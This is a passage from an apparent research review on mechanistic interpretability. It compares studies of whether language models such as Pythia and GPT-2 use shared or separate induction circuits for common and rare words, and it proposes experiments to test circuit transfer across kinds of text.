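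To find out what the differences do, the researchers started with the edges that all five conditions shared and added the edges found for only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others. If these edges carried out a computation for rare words, they should have helped much less with common ones. In all models except the smallest, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' improvement over the shared edges alone.

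The model needs more than the shared edges, and different searches can choose different additional edges. In the largest model, accuracy is about 12% with only the shared edges and about 97% with every outgoing edge of the same components. A test that keeps whole nodes would therefore make the shared edges look like a nearly complete circuit.

In every model, a disproportionate number of the edges common to all conditions come from previous-token heads. Heads with the typical induction pattern are also more common among these edges in the four larger models, and the weights connect them to earlier previous-token heads more strongly than they connect other heads in the same layers. This supports the two-step account of induction for both common and rare words.

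### How strong the evidence for one mechanism is

A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy the answer from the prompt after one cue and to use a memorised table after another. In six models, removing attention heads impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and removing MLPs did the reverse.

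The usual search found different circuits for the two cues. Circuits for the same cue overlapped by 0.79 on average, compared with 0.21 for different cues, and the edges specific to one cue didn't help with the other. However, these circuits were easier to tell apart because attention heads and MLPs are very different kinds of component. Two variants of induction that share most of their heads would be much harder to distinguish.

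The researchers also took the residual stream at the last position of one prompt, inserted it into another, and checked whether the model gave the first prompt's answer. Every model except the smallest did so at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts used the same frequency band. But this result is for the layer where the exchange worked best, which was in the last quarter of every model. By then, the model may already have copied the answer. The test therefore shows that the model encodes answers in a compatible way across prompts, but not that it found them by the same route.

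A small accuracy advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 also remained for a circuit's own frequency band. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the use of counterfactual values, because it wasn't statistically significant with mean ablation. In the three largest models, though, the estimated advantage was larger with mean ablation, reaching 0.069 in one, but it varied too much to be significant. Zero ablation does little to settle the question because the larger models performed near chance under it. The results rule out strong specialisation by word frequency, but not weak specialisation.

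Circuits also transferred broadly on subject-verb agreement, although low-frequency circuits were no longer consistently larger. The copying result therefore isn't unique to induction, but there were fewer tests on this second task.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies mostly address different questions. Rai and colleagues changed the form or difficulty of a task, which can require a different procedure, while Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the words, so the procedure could stay the same. Both studies found broad transfer on copying, the one kind of task they share.

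They do disagree about how much a difference between circuits means. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on common words were 71.7% accurate on rarer words, while circuits found on rare words were 92.1% accurate on common ones. By the standards of Rai and colleagues, this would probably count as transfer in only one direction. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the rare-word circuits being larger.

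Circuit size can't explain the one-way results of Rai and colleagues in the same way, since all their circuits keep 5% of the edges. But a harder variant may need more edges than an easier one, even if the model uses the same procedure for both. The harder variant's circuit would then tend to work on the easier variant, but not vice versa. The 86 one-way pairs are therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better candidates, but researchers would need to repeat the searches to confirm them.

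### Several explanations can fit one network

Repeating a search shows how stable its result is, but a stable circuit may not be the only correct one. Méloux and colleagues examined this problem of identifiability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using a network small enough that they could check every possible circuit. The network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

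Eighty-five circuits had perfect accuracy. On average, each was compatible with 535.8 ways of assigning logical operations to its parts. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The count is an underestimate, because it leaves out explanations that spread one operation over several neurons.

Language models are too large for such a count, and researchers can rule out some explanations with further interventions. Still, the result shows that perfect accuracy may not establish either where a computation happens or what it is. Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite separate work by Méloux and colleagues, who found that gradient-based attribution scores vary greatly between inputs. An average score can also hide this variation.

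### Testing induction on different kinds of text

Existing results only partly show whether GPT-2 small uses one circuit to continue repeated names, repeated random tokens and repeated phrases in ordinary text. Rai and colleagues studied repeated lists of names, using variants that differ in how much context the model has to match. In one variant, "Sam" is always followed by "Rachel". In another, "Tom" follows "Hanna Sam" and "Rachel" follows "John Sam", so matching "Sam" alone isn't enough. Circuits transferred between all these variants in all three models.

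Bayat Makou and colleagues study random words, but in different models. Neither study tests whether a circuit found on names also works on random words, or whether either kind of circuit works on ordinary phrases. Models can also produce similar-looking repetition through qualitatively different computations, according to Mahaut and Franzon (2025), as cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues.

Pooling all the prompts would give a stable average, but the mixed-task experiment shows that the circuit could be faithful to all three kinds of text even if the model processes them differently. Keeping only paths that recur in 60% of prompts, as in the skill-path method, could miss a mechanism that the model uses for just one of the three. Pooling is more useful for repeated searches on the same kind of text, where Bayat Makou and colleagues gained about 5 percentage points of accuracy by keeping the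 edges that most searches selected.

Splitting the prompts into groups avoids merging different mechanisms, but the groups can reflect the form of the prompts rather than separate mechanisms. In GPT-2 small and Llama, the grouping method put nearly all the simplest repeated lists into their own group, even though circuits transferred in both directions between these lists and the harder ones.

The researcher could therefore search for a circuit several times on each of the three kinds of text, then compare the circuits across kinds. Every test should use the same ablation and keep only the selected edges.

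| Measurement | Expected with one circuit | Expected with separate circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between circuits from different kinds of text | About the same as between repeated searches on one kind | Clearly lower |
| Score on another kind of text | Close to that of circuits found on that text | Much lower in both directions |
| Effect of adding edges found on only one kind to the shared edges | Similar gains on all three | Gains only on that kind |
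| Effect of removing a circuit found on one kind | Damage to all three | Damage mainly to that kind |

The last measurement should also include unrelated tasks, such as subject-verb agreement, just as JuntaLearner's evaluation subtracts damage to other tasks. If removing the circuit harms those tasks too, the circuit may contain parts that GPT-2 needs for almost any text. High transfer between the three kinds would then reveal little about induction.

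Results between these two extremes are quite possible. The same induction heads might copy the answer each time, while different earlier heads determine where they attend. Previous-token heads should write a tag for "Mary" into the vector at "John" in "Mary John … Mary", and into the vector at "table" in "Mary table … Mary". To check this, the researcher could replace the tag at "John" with the one from "table", and then with a tag for some other word. If both texts use the same kind of tag, the induction head should still attend to "John" after the first replacement but not after the second. If neither replacement changes its attention, the model probably finds "John" in another way, perhaps by its position.
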